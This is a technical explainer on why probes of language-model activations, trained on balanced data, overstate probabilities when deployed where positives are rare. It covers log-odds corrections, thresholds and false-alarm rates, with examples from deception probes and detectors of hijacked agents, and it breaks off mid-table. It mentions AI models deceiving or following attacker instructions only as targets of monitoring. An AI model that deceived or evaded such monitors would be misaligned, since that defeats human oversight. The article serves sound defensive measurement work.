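# Calibrating Probes Trained on Balanced Data for Deployment Where Positives Are Rare

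## What is a probe, and why is it usually trained on balanced data?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the internal state of a larger neural network, usually a language model. As the model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe takes such a list and returns a score for the property, for instance whether a statement is false or whether a request is harmful. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation. Wu and Wei (2026) call safety probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*.

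Researchers mostly train and test these probes on data in which about half the cases are positive. In monitored traffic, positives may be one case in a thousand or fewer. A probe can rank cases equally well in both settings and still output probabilities that are badly wrong on monitored traffic.

### The linear probe

The commonest probe is a logistic regression. Write x for the activation vector, w for a vector of weights of the same length and b for a single number, the intercept. The probe computes

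z = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first line multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products and adds b. The second line, the sigmoid function, maps z to a number p between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the case is positive. Solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds (or logit) of p. Log-odds of 0 correspond to p = 0.5, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

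Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training examples of −ln p for positives and −ln(1−p) for negatives. This loss penalises confident errors much more than hesitant ones. Most experimenters add an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, because a probe usually has many weights relative to its training data. Wu and Wei's linear probe, which reads one layer at the last token of the prompt, has 3,584 weights on a model with 7 billion parameters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a harder case, with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, where a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Accuracy is therefore informative only when measured on examples the probe has never seen.

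### Measuring a probe

The base rate, or prior, written π, is the share of cases in a population that are positive. A probe turns into an alarm once somebody picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, with these invented results:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) |
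| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 950 (true negatives) |

The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of positives that the probe flags, here 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 900 out of 950, or about 95%. TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single column of the table, so adding more negatives of the same kind doesn't change them. Precision changes with the base rate because it is calculated from both columns.

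AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC would be the same if every probability shrank to a tenth of its value. Wu and Wei measure their probes by 1 − AUROC. For probes that separate true statements from false ones, this error falls from 0.18 on a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion.

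Calibration is the property that AUROC misses. A probe is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability 0.7, about 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. To draw a reliability diagram, one sorts the predictions into bins and plots the fraction of positives in each bin against the average prediction there; a calibrated probe lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. In the two-class form in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) it is

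ECE = Σ P(i) · |o(i) − e(i)|

where P(i) is the share of all cases that fall in bin i, o(i) the fraction of those that are positive, and e(i) their average predicted probability.

ECE has known flaws, and they get worse when positives are rare. Pavlovic (2025) points out in *Understanding Model Calibration* that a classifier gets an ECE of zero if it always predicts the most common class, with that class's prevalence as its confidence. Similarly, a probe that returns the prevalence π for every input is perfectly calibrated but can't tell positives from negatives. Equal-width bins are also a problem. If one in a thousand cases is positive, a calibrated probe's outputs average 0.001, so at most 1% of them can be 0.1 or higher. With ten equal-width bins, at least 99% of cases then fall into the lowest one.

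The Brier score, the average squared difference between p and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), measures more than calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the standard decomposition, reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap averaged over bins, and resolution is the spread of the bins' positive rates around the overall rate. Uncertainty is π(1−π), which is 0.25 on a balanced set and about 0.001 when positives are one in a thousand. A probe that returns 0 for everything would score 0.001 in the second setting, which looks much better than almost any score on balanced data.

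### Why experimenters balance the classes

One reason to balance the data is to make the chance level easy to interpret. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models for academic references and found that, at fifteen references per prompt, the models got the author names right less than 14% of the time. A classifier that called every author field wrong would be over 86% accurate without using any activations. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their probes at a 1:1 ratio, where the same classifier would be 50% accurate.

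This is a good reason to balance the test data, but a weak one to balance the training data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on positives and the recall on negatives, has the same chance level whatever the mix. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses it with classes of 42 and 58. Imbalance in the training data also does not always bias the probe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses exactly 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives per concept, to keep imbalance from affecting either the accuracy estimate or the probe's direction. But the direction of its probes is the difference between the average positive activation and the average negative one. Class proportions do not affect that difference, except that unequal classes would make one of the two averages noisier.

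The proportions of positives and negatives matter for a probe trained with cross-entropy. If one case in a thousand is positive, a probe that ignores its input and always returns 0.001 has an average loss of about 0.008, so even perfect detection could reduce the loss by no more than that. On balanced data, the best constant answer has a loss of 0.69. A given penalty on the weights, added to the average loss, therefore constrains the probe far more when positives are rare. Training in small batches adds another problem, because about 94% of batches of 64 examples would contain no positives. These are reasons to give positives more weight, but not obviously reasons to discard negatives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) got better rankings on average by keeping the surplus negatives when they had ten positives or fewer.

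The other reasons for balancing come from experimental design. Many probe datasets consist of contrast pairs, two texts that differ only in what decides the label. Each pair has one positive and one negative, so the dataset is half positive. Researchers also match positives with negatives to remove giveaways such as topic and length. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to tell test questions from everyday requests to a chatbot. The test questions had a median length of 248 characters and the everyday requests 113, so a probe could have succeeded using length alone. Devbunova sampled the requests to match the questions' lengths, which left 1,076 of each.

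A probe can rely on format even when its training classes are equal in number and length. When Devbunova had everyday requests rewritten in the format of a test, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. The rate fell to 7.2% only after the probe was trained on data in which format and context varied independently. Careful matching often produces balanced classes, but balance is not evidence that the matching worked.

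### Three routes to balance

Balanced training gives the two classes equal total weight. Experimenters do this by building pairs with one example from each class, discarding examples of the more common class, or weighting the loss.

Wu and Wei built six datasets of paired examples, with up to a million examples each, because in many publicly available safety datasets a probe can predict the label from the words alone. One factual pair contains the true statement that a man served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. In a pair about harmful requests, one request asks which printer can make passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, go further with a probe for whether a video model has yet seen the evidence it needs to answer a question.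 They cross two questions with two clips from the same video, so that each clip is a positive for one question and a negative for the other. A classifier that uses only the pixels therefore can't score above an AUROC of 0.5.

A simpler method is to discard examples of the more common class, though this loses data. Most of the internal states studied in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) belong to the failed class, so the paper drops failed states at random until the ratio within each fold of the data is 50/50. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) instead repeats examples of the rarer class until each batch is roughly even.

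Weighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts in the loss. With n examples, n(c) of them in class c, the usual choice is to multiply the loss on each example in class c by n / (2·n(c)), which gives each class a total weight of n/2. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies balanced class weights to a training corpus of 168,440 samples to compensate for class imbalance.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses two of the routes. Its method, PROPEL, trains a language model to write practice tasks for other models, and a probe predicts whether a task is of useful difficulty, meaning that the target model solves it sometimes but not usually. For mathematics and coding puzzles, Wolf and colleagues had enough positives to discard the surplus negatives, which left equal classes of between 1,167 and 2,340 examples. For software engineering, where labelling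 a task is slow and expensive, they had only 362 positives and 1,395 negatives. Discarding the surplus would have removed 1,033 of the 1,757 rows, so they kept every row and weighted the loss to make each positive count about 3.9 times as much as a negative.

### Label shift

When such a probe is deployed, the base rate changes. If nothing else changes, statisticians call this label shift (also prior probability shift or prevalence shift). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it as a change in the distribution of labels, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Their example is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. During an outbreak, far more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. For a probe, p(x|y) stays the same if positives produce the same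 distribution of activations in deployment as in training, and negatives do too.

Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with this one. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of the label given the input, p(y|x), does not. For example, a chatbot's users might start to write about new subjects, while any particular message is as harmful as it would have been before. Under concept shift, the meaning of the label changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy shadows on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The same problem arises with a monitor when its operator rewrites the policy on what counts as harmful. Learning the new base rate does not help with concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues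 that coping with it requires further learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

How the data was balanced affects how well label shift describes the difference between training and deployment. Dropping negatives at random, or giving them less weight, doesn't change their distribution, so if the original data resembled deployment, only the base rate differs. Label shift is a less accurate description for hand-built pairs, because harmless requests written to match harmful ones are not a random sample of what people ask a chatbot.

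Even in the favourable case, the probe learns a frequency of positives that the experimenter chose to keep the experiment clean, and that frequency is wrong for deployment. Training with cross-entropy pushes the probe to match the frequencies in its training data, including the overall frequency of positives, which the intercept absorbs. The results of Wolf and colleagues may show this effect. Before any recalibration, their four probes for mathematics and coding had an ECE between 0.041 and 0.093, while the probe for software tasks had an ECE of 0.294. Positives made up 20.6% of the software data, but the weighting made them count as 50%, a difference of exactly 0.294. The match could be a coincidence, because this probe was also the least accurate of the five and the only one tested on entirely unfamiliar code repositories. Still, a probe would have exactly this ECE if its outputs averaged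 0.5 and were too high in every bin.

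## What does balanced training do to the probabilities a probe reports?

Balanced training raises a probe's log-odds by the same amount for every input, and that amount depends only on the base rate in deployment. When one case in a thousand is positive, the increase is 6.9, so an input with a 2% true probability of being positive gets an output of 95%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let f₁(x) be the density of the activation vector x among positives (roughly, how often positives produce activations close to x), and let f₀(x) be the same for negatives. In a population with base rate π, positives with activations near x turn up in proportion to π·f₁(x), and negatives in proportion to (1−π)·f₀(x). The probability that a case with activations x is positive is the positives' share of the total:

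P(positive | x) = π·f₁(x) / (π·f₁(x) + (1−π)·f₀(x))

The probability that it is negative has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other gives the odds:

P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) = [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] × [π / (1−π)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) + ln(π/(1−π))

The term ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the activations indicate a positive rather than a negative, regardless of how common positives are. The prior log-odds, ln(π/(1−π)), depend only on the proportion of positives, π. They are 0 when half the cases are positive, −4.6 when one in a hundred is, and −6.9 when one in a thousand is.

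On balanced data the prior term is zero, so the correct log-odds equal the log likelihood ratio. A probe that fits balanced data well therefore outputs the log likelihood ratio, which the sigmoid converts to a probability that is correct only if positives and negatives are equally common. In a population with base rate π, the probe's log-odds are too high by ln((1−π)/π).

Developers also deliberately train many medical scoring rules on more balanced classes than clinics see, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. Their paper uses the same rule for converting a probability from one prevalence to another.

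### A worked example

Suppose a probe reduces each case to a single score x. Among negatives the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and among positives they follow N(3,1). The log likelihood ratio is

ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) = x²/2 − (x−3)²/2 = 3x − 4.5

Suppose an ideal probe trained on balanced data has the logit 3x − 4.5 for a feature x. If one case in a thousand is positive in deployment, the correct log-odds are 3x − 11.4.

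At x = 2.5 the balanced logit is 3, so the probe outputs 95%. The correct log-odds are 3 − 6.9 = −3.9, or a probability of about 2%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In a test set with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, about 35 positives and 2 negatives score between 2.45 and 2.55. Among a million deployment cases, of which 1,000 are positive, the same range still contains about 35 positives, but about 1,750 negatives.

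Dividing the odds by 999 converts any output of a balanced probe to the true probability at this base rate:

| Probe's output | Log-odds | Score x in the example | True probability at π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.23 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 3.03 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 3.80 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 4.57 | 91% |

Only the scores are specific to the example. About ten out of eleven cases with an output of 0.99 are negative, even though that output looks like near-certainty. A case is equally likely to be positive or negative at an output of 0.999, and only about a fifth of positives in the example score that high.

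The error is constant in log-odds but not in probability. It is largest where the balanced log-odds are about 3.5, where the probe outputs 97% and the true probability is 3%. For a typical negative, with x = 0, the probe outputs 1.1% and the true probability is about one in 90,000. Nearly all cases are negatives, so even gaps of one percentage point add up. Over a million cases, the probe's outputs add up to an expected count of about 99,000 positives, when there are 1,000.

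The ECE in this example is about 0.098, which seems moderate for a hundredfold overestimate. To see where it comes from, let e be the probe's average output on negatives. A probe calibrated on balanced data has an average output of 0.5 on that data, so its average on positives must be 1 − e. At base rate π, its average output is then π(1−e) + (1−π)e, which exceeds π by e(1−2π). Since every output is too high, that excess is the ECE, apart from small effects of binning. A better probe has a smaller e, so the change in base rate produces a smaller ECE.

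The formula also bears on the software-engineering probe of Wolf and colleagues, whose ECE of 0.294 matched the gap between its weighted and actual shares of positives. If its test data had the same actual share, the prior alone could produce an ECE that large only if e = 0.5, meaning the probe could not separate the classes at all. A probe with any skill would need another source of error to reach that ECE.

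### Why the weights stay the same

The same algebra shows where the excess ends up in a logistic probe. Suppose that in deployment the true log-odds are w·x + b. Subtracting the prior log-odds leaves the log likelihood ratio, which is what balanced training fits:

ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) = w·x + b + ln((1−π)/π)

The weights w are unchanged, and the whole difference goes into the intercept.

Epidemiologists worked this out long before probes existed. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, following a random sample of people until some fall ill is very wasteful. In a case-control study, researchers instead recruit people who already have the disease (the cases) and a comparable number who do not (the controls), so their data is balanced in the same way as the probe's training data.

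Such a study preserves the odds ratio but not the odds themselves, as an invented example shows. In a town of a million people, 1,000 are ill. Records show that 800 of the ill and 99,900 of the 999,000 healthy were exposed to a certain chemical. The odds of illness are 800 to 99,900 with the exposure and 200 to 899,100 without it, so exposure multiplies the odds by 36. If the study includes all 1,000 ill people and a random 1,000 of the healthy, about 100 of those healthy people will have been exposed. The odds become 800 to 100 with the exposure and 200 to 900 without it. Their ratio is still 36, but each is now 999 times too high. In a logistic regression, the weight on exposure is ln 36, and the factor of 999 raises the intercept by ln 999, or about 6.9.

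Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000) recount the proof for logistic regression in general in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*. In 1972 J. A. Anderson showed that fitting an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data, ignoring how the researchers chose their subjects, still gives the maximum likelihood estimates. That proof covered only discrete inputs. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, extended the result to continuous inputs such as activations and found that the standard errors for the odds ratios are also correct. Breslow and colleagues also show that no other regular estimator has a lower variance in large samples, so ignoring the sampling scheme doesn't make the weights less precise.

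As Breslow and colleagues note, however, researchers cannot identify the intercept from case-control data alone, because the researchers themselves fixed the number of cases. Likewise, a probe's developer cannot learn anything about the base rate in deployment from balanced examples, no matter how many they collect.

King and Zeng (2001) brought the result to political science in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. For a sample in which a share ȳ of cases is positive, drawn from a population where the share is τ, they give the excess in the intercept as

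ln[((1−τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1−ȳ))]

When ȳ = 0.5, this reduces to ln((1−τ)/τ). King and Zeng's example has 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, of which 1,042 were at war. A researcher who kept every war and an equal number of peaceful observations would have far less data to collect, but would get an intercept about 5.7 too high. King and Zeng recommend such samples, provided the analyst adjusts for the sampling. When positives and negatives are equally easy to collect, equal numbers are close to the best design in many situations.

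King and Zeng note that epidemiologists usually credit this result to Prentice and Pyke, while econometricians credit a 1977 paper by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. King and Zeng also show that in a neural network with a sigmoid output, the difference changes only the constant in the last layer, so a small nonlinear probe has the same excess as a linear one.

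### Class weights have the same effect as discarding negatives

The probabilities from a probe trained with class weights do not reflect the actual share of positives in its training dataset, even though the dataset itself still looks imbalanced.

Take all the training cases with activations x, and let q be the fraction of them that are positive. If positives have weight v₁ and negatives v₀, these cases contribute to the cross-entropy in proportion to

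−v₁·q·ln p − v₀·(1−q)·ln(1−p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the output that minimises the loss:

p/(1−p) = (v₁/v₀) · q/(1−q)

Weighting multiplies the odds by v₁/v₀. With the usual balanced weights, that ratio is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, or (1−π)/π if the dataset has the deployment base rate. Discarding negatives or repeating positives until the classes are equal multiplies the odds by the same factor. Discarding negatives does this because it keeps all the positives and removes the same proportion of negatives everywhere. Wolf and colleagues used a weighting factor of about 3.9 for software tasks, which raises the fitted log-odds by about 1.35.

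Discarding negatives gives noisier results than weighting because it leaves fewer negatives to learn from. *Class flipping for uplift modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effect estimation* (2024) notes that weighting usually gives slightly better results, especially when data is scarce.

### The prior hidden in difference-of-means probes

Some probes involve no loss function at all, so it is less obvious that they contain a base rate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in a language model's activations. Their mass-mean probe takes the average activation of true statements, μ⁺, and of false ones, μ⁻, and computes

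θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p = σ(θ·x)

where σ is the sigmoid function. There is no intercept, because they first centre the data by subtracting the overall mean. On balanced data the overall mean lies halfway between μ⁺ and μ⁻, so p is 0.5 exactly at the midpoint.

Later work uses the same rule. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) build a difference-of-means probe for medical errors and explicitly place the boundary at the midpoint of the two projected means. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a sentence as grammatical when θ·x is above 0. Neither rule takes into account how common positives are.

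Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that R. A. Fisher published in 1936, shows where such a term belongs. In its modern form it assumes that each class follows a multivariate normal distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ (the table of variances and covariances of the activations). Under those assumptions the posterior log-odds are

(μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2) + ln(π/(1−π))

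The part that depends on x is zero at the midpoint between the class means. Leaving out the final term is the same as setting π to 0.5. In King and Zeng's one-dimensional version, where each class has variance 1, a case is equally likely to be positive or negative when x equals the midpoint plus ln((1−τ)/τ)/(μ₁−μ₀). For the running example, that is 1.5 + 6.9/3 = 3.8, the score in the table where the probe outputs 0.999 but the probability of a positive is 50%.

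Marks and Tegmark use a version with Σ⁻¹ when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which they note is the same as linear discriminant analysis. They prove in an appendix that its direction matches logistic regression's when the two classes are normally distributed with means θ and −θ. In that model, their formula also gives the exact posterior probability, but only if the classes are equally common.

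Centring the probe on deployment data would not supply the missing term. At a base rate of 0.001, the overall mean is almost the same as the mean of the negatives. In the running example, with Σ = 1 and θ = 3, centring would move the point where p = 0.5 from 1.5 down to 0.003, and nearly half of all negatives would get an output above 0.5. The correct adjustment would move that point up to 3.8.

In the plain version, without Σ⁻¹, θ·x also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, θ·x would be a hundred times larger, although the evidence would be the same. The sigmoid of θ·x is a usable score, but in general it is not a probability at any base rate.

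An equal prior can also enter through the choice of threshold. As a baseline, Marks and Tegmark prompt the language model to judge each statement. They call the result "calibrated" because they choose the cutoff that labels half the statements true. This rule suits a balanced test set, but on a stream with one positive in a thousand, it would flag half the inputs.

### Why AUROC does not reveal the error

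Adding a constant to every log-odds doesn't change the order of the cases, so AUROC stays the same. In the running example, it is 0.983 whether the logit is 3x − 4.5 or 3x − 11.4. More generally, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) note in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* that changing only the class proportions transforms the posterior probability monotonically, which preserves the order of the cases. Flores and colleagues describe AUROC as a measure of how well the scores would perform if they were ideally calibrated, which may be much better than the classifier's actual scores perform.

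This applies to the ideal posterior. With finite data, two probes trained on different mixtures will rank cases somewhat differently, which is how Tyagi and Heimersheim could get better rankings by keeping surplus negatives.

A calibration check on held-out data may not reveal the error either. If the held-out data are balanced like the training data, the curve for the probe in the running example lies exactly on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and its ECE is zero. Both checks are correct for the population they were run on. Detecting the error requires labelled cases in the deployment proportions, or test results reweighted to match them.

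Better training on the same data would not remove the error. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) illustrate this with a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. They drew points from three overlapping normal distributions and used the best possible classifier for the original class shares of 10%, 60% and 30%. They then used the classifier to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should contain the true label with a chosen frequency. When the shares changed to 30%, 20% and 50%, the sets contained the true label less often than intended. Reweighting by the ratio of new shares to old restored the intended frequency.

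### When the result is exact

The shift is exactly ln((1−π)/π), with unchanged weights, only if the probe has the right form, which for a linear probe means that the log likelihood ratio is a linear function of the activations. This holds when both classes are normally distributed with equal covariances, but not when their covariances differ. Suppose the positives in the running example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The log likelihood ratio would then curve upwards, with a slope of about 1.8 where the two classes are equally likely on balanced data, and about 3.7 where they are equally likely at a base rate of 0.001. A straight line cannot match both slopes, so the best-fitting weight would depend on the training mixture. Changing the intercept of a probe trained on balanced data could not make it fully match one trained at the base rate.

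The theorems also describe what happens as the training set grows. When a probe has so many weights that it can separate its training classes perfectly, the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, because larger weights always reduce the loss. A penalty on the weights keeps them finite but also partly determines how confident the outputs are. Mishra and colleagues trained penalised logistic probes on 400 medical facts, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and found the raw scores severely miscalibrated. Their test sets were balanced too, so a changed base rate cannot explain the miscalibration.

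Training at the natural base rate also produces an error in small samples, but in the opposite direction. King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. For a simple model with one fixed slope, they approximate the bias in the intercept as (π−0.5)/(nπ(1−π)), where n is the number of examples. With 10 positives among 10,000 examples, the intercept is too low by about 0.05. The approximation gives zero for a balanced sample, so in this simple case balancing removes the small bias but makes the intercept too high by 6.9.

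Finally, the change between training and deployment must be pure label shift. King and Zeng give an example that violates this condition, a study comparing liver-cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients have cancer, but they have also sought medical care and taken the right tests, and the regression can't separate these differences. Some balancing methods themselves break the condition. SMOTE, a popular method, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that the analytic correction for a changed prior repairs the probabilities after random discarding but not after SMOTE, because the artificial examples change the distribution of the positives.

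## What happens to thresholds and false alarms when positives are rare?

Under label shift, a probe with a fixed threshold has the same TPR and FPR in deployment as in testing. Its precision still falls, because deployment has many more negatives per positive, and so more false alarms per true positive.

The best threshold also changes with the base rate. This is a separate problem from the fall in precision, although both can appear as many false alarms. When positives are rarer, precision falls even for a perfectly calibrated probe. Recalibrating the probabilities removes no false alarms unless the operator also raises the threshold, and a higher threshold misses more positives.

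### Precision at a given base rate

Among N cases, πN are positive, and the probe flags πN·TPR of them. It also flags (1−π)N·FPR of the negatives. Precision is the share of all these flags that fall on positives, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

For a probe with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, this gives:

| Base rate | True alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
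|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Once the base rate is below 1%, each further tenfold drop removes nine out of ten true alarms but barely changes the number of false alarms.

The formula is simpler in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR/FPR) × π/(1−π)

This is Bayes' rule again, with a flag as the evidence and TPR/FPR as its likelihood ratio, which is 95 for the probe in the table. TPR cannot exceed 1, so at an FPR of 1% the ratio cannot exceed 100. At a base rate of 0.1%, catching every positive would therefore raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of benign interactions through. Its precision is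 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. To reach about the same precision at a base rate of 0.1%, it has to let 99.9% of benign interactions through.

A probe can have a higher detection rate on one model than on another but much lower precision. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests lie detectors on Chinese language models that give false answers about politically sensitive topics. On one model, Qwen3-32B, a probe flagged 85.7% of untruthful answers and 43.0% of truthful ones. On a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 68.7% and 3.2%. If 1% of answers were untruthful, precision would be about 2% on the first model and 18% on the second. The 3.2% has an uncertainty of 3 percentage points, but even a false positive rate of 6.2% would give a precision of 10%.

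### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

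Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. There are perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its FPR has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Axelsson concludes that detectors are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, rather than by how well they recognise intrusions.

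Axelsson also considers how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so an FPR of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One person could check them all, but Axelsson expects that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. There were no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

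Axelsson compared published detectors with his requirement and found that a few came close, but several had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high. The requirement depends on an assumed number of intrusions. He also notes that at such base rates a detector, however poor, is almost always right when it raises no alarm, because almost nothing is an intrusion.

### A deception probe at a 1% false positive rate

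One of the best-known probe results, a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%, comes from *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe its design in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training examples are statements of fact, paired with instructions that tell the model to be honest or to deceive. Each statement is cut off five words before its end, and the probe trains on one layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions unrelated to deception.

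Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported result only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The code pools the token scores from all the Alpaca replies and sets the threshold at their 99th percentile, although the probe scores each reply by the average over its tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using the reply averages instead, the TPR on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. A lower TPR on the same scores means a higher threshold, so the original threshold probably flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca replies.

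At a base rate of 0.1% and a true FPR of 1%, a TPR of 96% gives a precision of 8.8%, and a TPR of 73.2% gives 6.8%. The correction therefore reduces detections by nearly a quarter but lowers precision by only two percentage points. Precision depends more on the FPR, and the 1% figure applies only to Alpaca replies. Real traffic also contains honest text that looks more like deception, such as fiction, which the probe may flag more often.

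Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much the choice of negatives affects the false-alarm rate. Their detectors use the record of an AI agent's tool calls, not its activations, to detect whether it has followed an attacker's instructions. One logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign records but 38.7% of benign records designed to be hard. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary negatives and 3.9% with only hard ones. The bias can also run the other way. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns that a developer who measures false alarms only on deliberately difficult cases may overestimate them for typical traffic.

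### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed positive, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it costs (1−p)·c_FP on average and ignoring it costs p·c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p/(1−p) > c_FP/c_FN

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the likelihood ratio times π/(1−π). Dividing by the prior odds gives the cost-minimising rule, which is to flag a case when

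f₁(x)/f₀(x) > (1−π)·c_FP / (π·c_FN)

A well-fitted probe trained on balanced data outputs 0.5 when the likelihood ratio is 1. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore optimal only if (1−π)·c_FP equals π·c_FN, where π is the base rate and c_FP and c_FN measure how bad a false alarm and a miss are. This holds when the classes are equally common and both errors are equally bad. At a base rate of 0.001, the same threshold is optimal only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

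In the running example, where negatives follow N(0,1) and positives N(3,1), a probe output of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 1.50. At a base rate of 0.001, this threshold has a TPR of 93%, an FPR of 6.7% and a precision of 1.4%. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the probe should flag an input only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999, which raises the threshold to 3.80. The FPR then falls to 0.007% and precision rises to about 75%, but the probe catches only 21% of positives.

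Among a million cases, of which 1,000 are positive, the default threshold of 1.50 results in about 66,800 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. A threshold of 3.80 results in about 860, mostly misses. Flagging nothing results in 1,000 errors, all misses. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, 3.80 is the best possible threshold, yet it results in only 14% fewer errors than flagging nothing, while the default results in about 67 times as many.

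Equal costs are a poor assumption for most monitors, however. If a miss costs more, the threshold comes down again:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best cut | Balanced probe's output there | TPR | False alarms per million | Misses per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 0.999 | 21% | 72 | 789 | 75% |
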